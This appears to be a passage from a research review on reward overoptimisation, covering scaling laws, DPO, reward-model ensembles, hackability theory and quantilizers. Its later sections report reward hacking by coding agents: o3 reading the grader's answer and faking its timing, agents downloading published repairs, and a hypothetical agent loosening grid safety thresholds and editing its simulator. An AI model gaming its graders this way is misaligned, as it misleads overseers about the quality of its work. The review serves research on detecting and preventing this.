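The part involving K comes from a general inequality. The average of any quantity under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under the old distribution. We can apply this to t × (reward − μ) for any positive t. Because the original model's rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2. After dividing by t, the bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it limits the gain to σ√(2K). This is the same bound that limited a light-tailed reward to a rise of 0.2 for 0.02 nats.

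The part involving M comes from counting. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so each of the others still has an expected reward of μ. No method of using the data can therefore beat picking the best of about 2pM normal draws. The expected maximum of that many draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where the added 1 allows for choosing an average response instead.

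Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that comes close to the upper bound. They take a set of about √(2M) responses and compare every pair in it once, which needs no more than M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. For each prompt, the procedure draws about e^K suitable responses from this set at random and returns the highest-ranked one, which uses at most K nats of the KL budget. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so when both the data and the KL budget are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. If some labels are wrong, the procedure ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win. The constant then changes, but the gain still grows with M and K in the same way.

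The researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they recorded each proxy's highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats). They repeated this with a calculated version of KL-penalised RL, which reweights the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy scores. The table gives the share of variation (R²) that each formula explains in four of the ten settings. With noisy labels, about a third of the preferences differed from the noiseless ones.

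| Proxy and method | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, best-of-n | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, best-of-n | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, best-of-n | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, reweighting | Noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

These results are strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M, but much weaker evidence for √log M over log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M plotted against log M departs from a straight line by only about 4 per cent of its range, so the two formulas are hard to tell apart. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. Each fit also had a free intercept and slope, so the experiment tested the shape of the law but not the constant that the theory predicts.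 Encouragingly, the shape held even though the theory assumes normally distributed gold scores and the actual scores were somewhat skewed.

When data are the bottleneck, the law implies that further improvement takes much more data. If p is ignored, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises the theoretical gain by about 17 per cent. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase by 9 per cent. (A small p would make these percentages larger.) To double the gain, a developer has to quadruple log M, for example by going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Ten times as many comparisons also justify about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, since ln 10 is about 2.3. For best-of-n, that means about ten times as many draws per request.

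### Why a ceiling is compatible with a fall

According to this law, the attainable gain levels off once K exceeds roughly log M, but the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiment fell after their peak. The law limits the gain anyone could achieve with the data, whereas the falling scores come from optimising a model against one particular reward model.

The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Like the shrunken estimates in Smith and Winkler's remedy, this proxy already allows for uncertainty. A policy's expected gold reward therefore equals its expected proxy reward, and optimising harder can't reduce it. Once optimisation has used all the information in the comparisons, the curve goes flat. A trained reward model falls short of this ideal because it gives some unfamiliar responses scores that the data do not justify.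 Stronger optimisation finds more of those responses, so the gold score drops below the ceiling.

Aouad and colleagues fitted the law only to the best gold score for each M, so the fit would hold whether or not the scores fell at larger n. They also used the gold model to find the best n. A developer who used the formula to set K at about log M would still need an independent check on quality, because the formula doesn't show how far a particular reward model is from the ideal one.

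### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. In the best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original probability acts as an implicit reward.

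Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths. They used GPT-4 as the judge instead of a gold reward model, and measured how often it preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, performance often peaked after training on a quarter of the data. The RL formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

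The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it and showed little or none under IPO. In the earlier experiment, the language model's size had a weak effect, but larger reward models were more robust. These results seem compatible because the language model in DPO also serves as the reward model.

DPO can go wrong even though it uses no separate reward model. Suppose there are three possible answers, the original model gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons between those two, with each winning once. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the first two answers and is lowest when they are equally likely, whether each has a probability of 50 per cent or 1 per cent. If each has 1 per cent, the model gives the third answer 98 per cent of the time, even though nobody has ever rated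 it. Real preference data cover a tiny part of all possible answers, so the loss leaves much of the model's behaviour undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues also found no strong relationship between the training loss and the win rate, so a developer watching the loss would not have seen the decline in quality.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one model's mistakes should score lower on the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tested three ways of combining the scores, which were taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic, because they lower an answer's reward when the models disagree about it.

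Suppose five reward models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all five score another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5, only because of one outlying score. The second ranks higher if answers are compared by their lowest score, 2.5 against 2. It also ranks higher if half the variance is subtracted from the mean, since the first answer's variance of 4 reduces its result to 1, while the second has no variance and stays at 2.5.

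Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some runs, flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Neither pessimistic method overoptimised under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Averaging the reward models' scores did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. All three methods still beat a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent without noise and 75 per cent with it. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably worsened the final result.

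Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different candidates out of 16 more than half the time. This diversity made ensembles more effective. With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries selected using a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and to 90 per cent for ensembles whose members came from different runs.

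Even in the most diverse ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, about half its answers became lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, while those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which presumably made them harder to fault. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so neither averaging nor a penalty for disagreement could prevent them. An ensemble can represent uncertainty well in borderline cases while its members still make the same mistakes on answers far from anything in their training data.

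Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much shared errors matter. If J reward models each have error variance σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces error variance only as much as averaging 1.67 independent ones, and no number of models can do better than two independent ones. For errors with light tails, the mean score overestimates the best of n answers by at most √(2v ln n), apart from any constant offset. If the errors are normal, v is the variance of the mean error. Adding models reduces v, but not below the variance of the error they share, and sampling more answers keeps raising the bound.

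Researchers cannot detect an error shared by every reward model in an ensemble from the scores alone. If every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better and the models had no such error. Researchers need an outside measure of quality to tell these cases apart, so high agreement within an ensemble is weak evidence that its scores are right.

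Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that pessimism requires or to apply it more generally. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of gold scores and replaced separate reward models with one model that has several output layers. This saves computation, but the output layers are more likely to share errors because they share a network. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to the implicit rewards of several DPO models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for a reward model that outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. Neither of the last two methods provides the outside measure of quality needed to address shared errors.

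### The gold model is also a proxy

In all these experiments, a model's output stands in for the true goal. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. In one example of this mismatch, they asked the language model, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 sampling returned "A sponge", the standard answer to the riddle, with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a laboured description of a pothole as a structural vulnerability, which had a higher gold score of 0.55.

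Errors that the proxy and the gold model share hide overoptimisation, because both scores rise while people would see the answers get worse. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this. Their main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same kind of comparisons as the smaller ones. They found more cases in which quality fell during reinforcement learning when they used a separate language model not trained on those comparisons. The peaks in gold-model experiments may therefore come later, and look higher, than they would if people judged the answers.

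Afrin and Shihab point out that estimating the error of each reward model in an ensemble by subtracting one evaluator's score adds that evaluator's own noise equally to every estimate. Even if the noise is independent of the reward models' errors, it looks exactly like an error the models share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two evaluators with unrelated errors and measuring how the two sets of estimates vary together, which cancels the noise. The method is most credible when the evaluators work differently, for example when one is an exact check of correctness and the other is a language model. Open-ended requests such as writing advice have no exact check, and two closely related language models may well make the same mistakes.

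## When a fixed objective can safely be maximised

In gold-model experiments, researchers can find the peak in gold score only by optimising past it, one reward model at a time. Developers would rather know in advance that a system can maximise a fixed proxy without damaging the goal, and several groups of theorists have looked for conditions that would guarantee this. Almost no proxy is safe under the strictest definition, and applying the looser definitions requires facts about the proxy or the environment that developers seldom have.

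Most of the results are about agents that act over many steps. An agent's state is the situation it is in, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy's return is the average total reward an agent collects by following it, usually with later rewards counting for less.

### Proxies that cannot mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if one policy can have a higher proxy return than another but a lower true return. Otherwise the two rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. The definition covers every pair of policies because nobody can predict what route training will take or where it will stop.

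"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates the difference between hackable and unhackable proxies with a robot that cleans some or all of three rooms. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1, and the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable, because raising its score never lowers the true value. To gain a point, the robot must clean one more of the two rewarded rooms, and the most it can lose by doing so is a clean kitchen, which has the same value. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen but is worth less to the owner. When the rooms differ in value, a proxy that just counts clean rooms may or may not be hackable, depending on how large the differences are. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and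 2, it is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone but is worth only 2.5.

In these examples the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, even the first pair fails. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else earns 0.5 on both measures. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 in true value. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy despite having the lower true value.

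Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the agent can choose any randomised policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a linear function of its visit counts, which record how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state. An agent that can mix actions can adjust these counts slightly in any direction the environment permits. Each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest, and if these directions differ, some small step raises the proxy's return while lowering the other's. Considering only policies with a nearly maximal proxy return doesn't help, because the agent can make such steps among those policies too. A finite list of policies always allows some useful unhackable pair, but neural network training isn't limited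 to a short list of policies.

The definition is too strict to tell developers which proxies to worry about. Suppose the robot's proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and 0.5 for the kitchen, while the owner values all three equally. The proxy is hackable under the definition, but the policy that maximises it cleans the whole house, as the owner wants. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative and suggest using learned rewards as aids to training rather than as specifications to maximise. They leave open the question of when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

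### Why the path first helps and then turns away

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) used the same linearity to explain why the true return often rises before it falls. The visit counts of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces in a space of many dimensions. Its corners are policies that always take the same action in a given state. Each reward is a direction in this space, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards differ. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

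The simplest useful case is a model that gives one of three answers to a single request. Its policy is three probabilities that sum to 1, so the polytope is a triangle. Suppose answers X, Y and Z have goal values of 10, 0 and 6 and proxy scores of 5, 0 and 7, which puts the angle between goal and proxy at about 40 degrees. If the model starts with equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it takes the following path.

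| Point on the path | X | Y | Z | Average proxy | Average goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Edge of the triangle | 42% | 0% | 58% | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The path first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which raises the goal whenever the angle between the proxy and the goal is below 90 degrees. Here, this mainly lowers the probability of the worthless answer Y. When that probability reaches zero, the path meets the edge of the triangle and has to follow it. From there, the only way to raise the proxy is to shift probability from X to Z, which lowers the goal.

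In a larger problem, the path meets many faces and changes direction at each one. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. When the gain slows, the path has turned further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of lowering the true return grows as optimisation continues. The true return may still keep rising to the end.

To see how often declines occur, researchers simulated small environments of at most 512 states: grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and randomly connected states. For each environment they drew two rewards at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The experiments produced 30,400 data points. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The decline was usually larger for proxies further from the true reward,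 and smaller for agents that gave little weight to the future. The number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3 per cent depends on how the researchers generated the environments and proxies, so it can't be used to estimate how often a language model's reward will fail.

The geometry also gives a rule for stopping before the true return falls. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the path has turned by an angle φ from the proxy's direction, it may be up to φ + θ away from the true reward's direction. The true return can fall only if that sum exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance, as a share of what it would be with no faces in the way, the developer should stop when that share falls below sin θ. The threshold is 17 per cent for θ = 10 degrees and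 64 per cent for θ = 40 degrees. In the triangle the share drops to 28 per cent at the edge, so the developer should stop there, with the goal at 7.7.

In the experiments the rule prevented every decline, but it lost an average of about 10 per cent of the true reward in the randomly connected environments and 44 per cent in the cliff grids. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1 per cent, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the average loss there. The rule loses reward because it guards against the worst reward compatible with θ. If the goal values of X, Y and Z were 6, 0 and 10, continuing to Z would raise the goal to 10, but a developer who knew only that the angle was at most 40 degrees would stop at 8.3.

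If the developer sets the upper limit for the angle between goal and proxy too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive check, such as expert judgement, but a check on ordinary outputs could easily underestimate it. In Gans's three-output example, goal and proxy had a correlation of 0.88 on ordinary outputs. Treating that correlation as a cosine gives an angle of 28 degrees, but the actual angle is 90 degrees because the geometry gives the rare bad output the same weight as the two common ones. The method also requires visit counts, which developers of large systems can only approximate from samples.

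### How much information a safe objective would need

A small loss and a disaster both count as failures in these two analyses. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to isolate the disasters in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes and not the actions themselves. The developer fixes the objective before knowing what the agent will learn about its environment. The agent then learns everything relevant and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

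Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. Contemporary value is the best average result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the goal. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage. Primordial value is the average result when an extremely capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to what people want. If the same robot had superhuman abilities and maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images, it might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly. True rewards lie between −1 and 1, and Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where primordial value is close to zero and contemporary value is well above it. Performance is catastrophic below a threshold v, which the analyst sets between these two values.

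In one practical example, a utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software for an energy grid, and rewards it for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent taking random actions would be unlikely to get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

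The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe, in bits:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))].

Here b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. The attainability p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about an outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where that chance is highest. With a threshold of 0.5 and b = 0.01, the bracket equals 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits.

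A simplified case explains the multiplication. All outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group. The developer can't know which group it will be, so the top-scoring outcome has to be good in a large share of the groups. With no information, a top-scoring outcome is good 1 per cent of the time. Raising that to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits per group.

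With these particular numbers, the total is a manageable 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the 90,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used to train a reward model would be far too few, but a few million might be enough. A reward model built on a language model also starts with whatever the language model learned about people's preferences from its pretraining text.

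Marklund and colleagues expect realistic requirements to be far greater. For the coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. They estimate that describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might take millions or billions of terabytes. However, the bracket in the formula depends on how rare good outcomes are, and a long description does not by itself make an outcome rare. For the bracket to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That is conceivable if almost every possible arrangement of the world is worthless, but it is a much stronger claim than saying b is close to zero.

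The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences aren't independent in this way. A utility company that wants to avoid a blackout on Tuesday also wants to avoid one on Wednesday, so nobody needs to specify the two separately.

Marklund and colleagues reply with a second theorem, in which similar outcomes form groups with identical rewards inside each group and independent rewards between groups. The formula stays the same, but p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a given group. They argue that this chance may be no larger than before, because in a deterministic environment similar outcomes may all be attainable or all be unattainable. In that case the requirement remains 2.3 million bits. At the other extreme, a group might contain a million outcomes, each independently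 attainable with a one-in-a-million chance. The agent can then reach at least one with 63 per cent probability, and the requirement drops to 3.7 bits.

So the reply succeeds only if similar outcomes become attainable together, which the theorem doesn't establish. An agent could keep an energy grid running in countless ways, and it seems unlikely that all of them would be impossible at once. But a group containing every outcome in which the grid runs would include some that people would hate, such as one where the agent has locked out the grid's operators. With smaller groups, it is more realistic to assume that all outcomes in a group have the same reward, but each group is harder to reach. Nobody has measured where real preferences fall between these extremes.

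### A revised definition of catastrophe

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) abandons both reference points. An early version of the first paper measured catastrophe against a capable agent with an unrelated goal. Its three authors now consider this problematic because it's not obvious what such an agent would achieve in a given environment.

The new upper reference point is baseline value, the result if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one is orthogonal value, the value of events that are independent of what people want and follow the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. In Minecraft, a game in which players build cities from blocks, such a distribution might fill every position with a random block or leave them all empty. Either would destroy the player's city, but random blocks are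 very unlikely to form the city the player would most hate, so orthogonal value is well above the worst case.

Performance is η-catastrophic if it is no better than η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value. In a worked example on a 48-by-48 grid, baseline value is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0, so an average performance of 3.9 is ½-catastrophic, meaning the agent has undone half of what people had gained or were about to gain. A household robot that breaks a vase also does worse than baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the gap between baseline and orthogonal value.

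This scale improves on a single threshold, although it depends somewhat on the programming language used to define simplicity. The information bound still uses the old definition. The later paper also gives a reason to doubt another of the bound's conditions, that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable. Marklund and colleagues observe that the current world reflects people's preferences, because people have shaped it and evolved in it. If so, the outcomes an agent can reach from the present are probably better than arbitrary ones, and a safe objective may need less information than the theorem implies.

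### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

The usual remedy is to limit how much the agent optimises the proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits a developer can supply, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimisation gives a better result than contemporary value. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

In their model, the agent starts with equal probabilities on all the best uninformed policies, and a KL penalty keeps it close to that mixture. A larger λ means a weaker penalty, and so more optimisation pressure. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward at first changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the policies' proxy and true values. So even a slight positive covariance makes the proxy helpful at the start, as long as the starting policies aren't all equally good. A developer can't use the theorem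 to choose λ or to predict the size of the gain, which could be negligible with a proxy of only a few bits. Marklund and colleagues regard updating the objective during use as a way to give up less value, but they have not yet analysed it.

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the "quantilizer", which puts a numerical limit on optimisation. It starts with a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the actions a human expert might take. It ranks those actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any measure of harm that is never negative, the average harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's average.

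With q = 0.01 the multiplier is 100. If one in a million of the expert's actions would destroy a customer's data, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's actions would. This holds even if the destructive actions have the highest proxy scores and nobody has thought of the danger. Similarly, best-of-n sampling never makes an output more than n times as likely, so best-of-100 multiplies any expected harm by at most 100.

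The guarantee is useful only against harms that are much rarer than q. In Gans's example, the bad output had a base probability of 2 per cent and the highest proxy score, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would always return it. The multiplier also compounds if the agent quantilizes each step separately, so over three steps a harmful sequence could become 100³, or a million, times as likely.

A quantilizer gives up exceptional results for the same reason that it limits exceptional harm. If the expert would find a brilliant solution one time in a million, the quantilizer finds it at most one time in 10,000, and it cannot find a solution that the expert would never try.

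### Penalising change in the states an agent visits

Quantilizers don't use any information about how good the proxy is. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin with a base policy and require the proxy to be positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. In one of their test environments, where a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic among human drivers, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because higher speeds accompany shorter commutes in ordinary driving. They call a proxy hackable if maximising it gives a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in its proofs and describes it as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. The disagreements between proxy and true reward that make almost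 every pair hackable under the earlier definition matter here only if maximising the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy return minus a suitable penalty gives a lower limit on the improvement in true return. The penalty depends on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the old and new visit frequencies. To calculate it, take the factor by which each combination of state and action has become more frequent, subtract 1, square the result, and average over the base policy's behaviour. If both returns are measured in standard deviations under the base policy and r is the correlation, one such limit is

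true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

This follows from splitting the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder. The remainder averages zero under the base policy and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the visit frequencies can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward. When χ² = 1, the proxy can gain at most 1 standard deviation. A gain above 0.44 standard deviations then guarantees that the true reward has improved if the correlation is 0.9, but the gain must exceed 0.87 if the correlation is 0.5.

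Standard RLHF instead penalises the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities of actions. This differs in two important ways, the first of which is that it uses KL rather than χ² divergence. The earlier policy that exploited a heavy-tailed reward had a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the original model but a χ² divergence of about a million, so a χ² penalty would strongly discourage it.

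The other difference is whether the divergence is measured on actions or on states. Suppose a coding agent takes 500 steps per task, and the original version switches off the tests at its first step in one task out of a thousand. A new version always does so and otherwise acts as before. The KL divergence between their actions is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, at the first step, which averages 0.014 nats per step over the task. But the new version spends nearly all its time in states where the tests are off, compared with 0.1 per cent for the original. Measured on the states visited, the KL divergence is about 6.9 nats and the χ² divergence about 1,000. For a chatbot that gives a single answer and then stops, the difference between actions and states largely disappears, and only the choice between KL and χ² remains.

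Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. They could not compute a large model's visit frequencies exactly, so they trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used it to estimate the divergence. In all four environments, penalising changes in the states visited led to better true returns than penalising changes in actions. In some, they struggled to find an action penalty that prevented reward hacking and still allowed much improvement. Results also tended to depend less on the strength of the penalty with χ² divergence than with KL.

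To set that strength from the theory, a developer must estimate the correlation by scoring a sample of the base policy's behaviour against the true goal. The choice of base policy also matters. Marklund and colleagues point out that doing worse than a very good base policy need not be harmful, and that comparing against a single policy can't distinguish a slight loss from a severe one. If the new policy visits a state the base policy never reaches, the χ² divergence becomes infinite. Keeping the guarantee therefore means forgoing any improvement that depends on reaching such states, even when the proxy is right about them.

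## When a system exploits its automated grader

A coding agent can interfere with its own grading, for example by switching off its tests. It runs commands on a computer that may also hold the tests, and the grader then runs the agent's code. The agent can get full marks by fixing the program, by altering the tests, or by finding the outputs the tests expect and writing code that returns them. By contrast, when a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of 100 answers, the reward model may overrate the winner, but nothing in the answers changes how it calculates scores.

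Checking the tests in advance gives little warning of this kind of causal Goodhart. Programmers normally don't tamper with the tests, so a developer who tried the tests on ordinary human code would find nothing wrong with them.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, describes several cases of reward hacking by OpenAI's o3. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The grader computed the correct answer, then checked and timed the submitted program. o3's program looked up the grader's answer, returned it, and interfered with the timing, so the program appeared to be correct and almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Older systems that hacked their rewards, such as a game-playing agent that circled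 for points instead of finishing a boat race, had no general knowledge of what their designers intended.

o3 exploited its grader far more often on some tasks than on others. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of software tasks, but in every run of one task from a second set, on AI research. The tasks in the second set were harder, and agents could read the whole scoring function, which may have given them the idea of exploiting it and made that easier to do. METR thinks it may have missed many cases, because its two ways of finding suspicious runs each caught some that the other missed.

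### How training spreads an exploit

o3 received no reward in METR's tests, so it presumably learned to exploit graders during training, where exploits are rewarded. When an attempt happens to exploit a flaw in the grader, it receives full reward, and training makes similar attempts more common in the next round.

Whether an agent comes to rely mainly on exploits depends on how often it would succeed without them. Suppose an agent starts with these chances on two tasks whose tests have the same flaw.

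| Task | Repairs the program | Exploits the tests | Fails | Exploits as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 1% | 49% | 2% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 91% |

If training multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by the same factor until nearly all attempts pass, the last column stays the same. The agent then repairs the easy program 98 per cent of the time and exploits the tests on the hard one 91 per cent of the time. A KL penalty gives no protection on the hard task, because always exploiting the tests requires less divergence (4.6 nats) than always repairing the program (6.9 nats).

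Exploits may also transfer between tasks more easily than repairs do, because each bug needs its own repair, while one way of fooling a test program can work on every task that uses that program. Rewarding a system for exploits on hard tasks can therefore make exploits more common on easy ones.

Some evidence that training makes models more likely to exploit their graders comes from comparing related models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark that compared two DeepSeek models on identical tasks. The exploit rate was 0.6 per cent for one and 13.9 per cent for the other, which had additional reinforcement learning. Because this is a single pair of models, we can't infer much from it about how large the effect is elsewhere.

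Two Chinese developers saw this happen during training. Both trained agents on bugs from real open-source projects, whose later history contains the correct repairs. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the standard copies of these projects mistakenly still included the later versions. Xiaomi's team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the flawed copies, counted the commands in its transcripts that are typical of looking for the repair, and found that the model learned to look for it. The team then replaced the copies and checked repeatedly that its own model no longer did this.

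According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba removed the later versions, but agents in the later stages of training found other ways to get the published repairs over the internet. The team could not cut off internet access because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to the project and a tool for downloading, and gives the agent the reason.

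The report plots performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks, with and without this blocker. As the unblocked agent became more capable, it learned to retrieve the answers. With the blocker in place, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 steps during training, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. After reading transcripts by hand, the team concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated reward hacking, though this check could find only exploits that a reader would recognise.

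The Qwen team was less confident a few months later in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which argues that no fixed reward stays effective as coding agents become more capable. It lists ways an agent can satisfy the grader without debugging anything, such as fetching a finished fix, searching for discussions that contain it, or changing the settings that decide which tests run. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) interprets the Qwen results as showing that penalising these behaviours reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

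A sensible programmer might look up a published repair, and a customer with a broken program might be glad of it. Doing so counts as reward hacking here because the developers wanted the agent to learn debugging. An agent that learns to find answers instead will be less useful on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Developers can also make the grader itself harder to exploit. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, treats the agent's code as a possible attack. Its grader rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the reward. A failed build or a missing test scores zero, so an agent can't pass by preventing tests from running. During development, its developers also tested the graders with submissions designed to score without doing the work. On the benchmark with the DeepSeek comparison, similar measures cut exploits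 by about 88 per cent without making correct solutions rarer. Such measures mainly address tampering and theft, though, and don't fill gaps in the tests.

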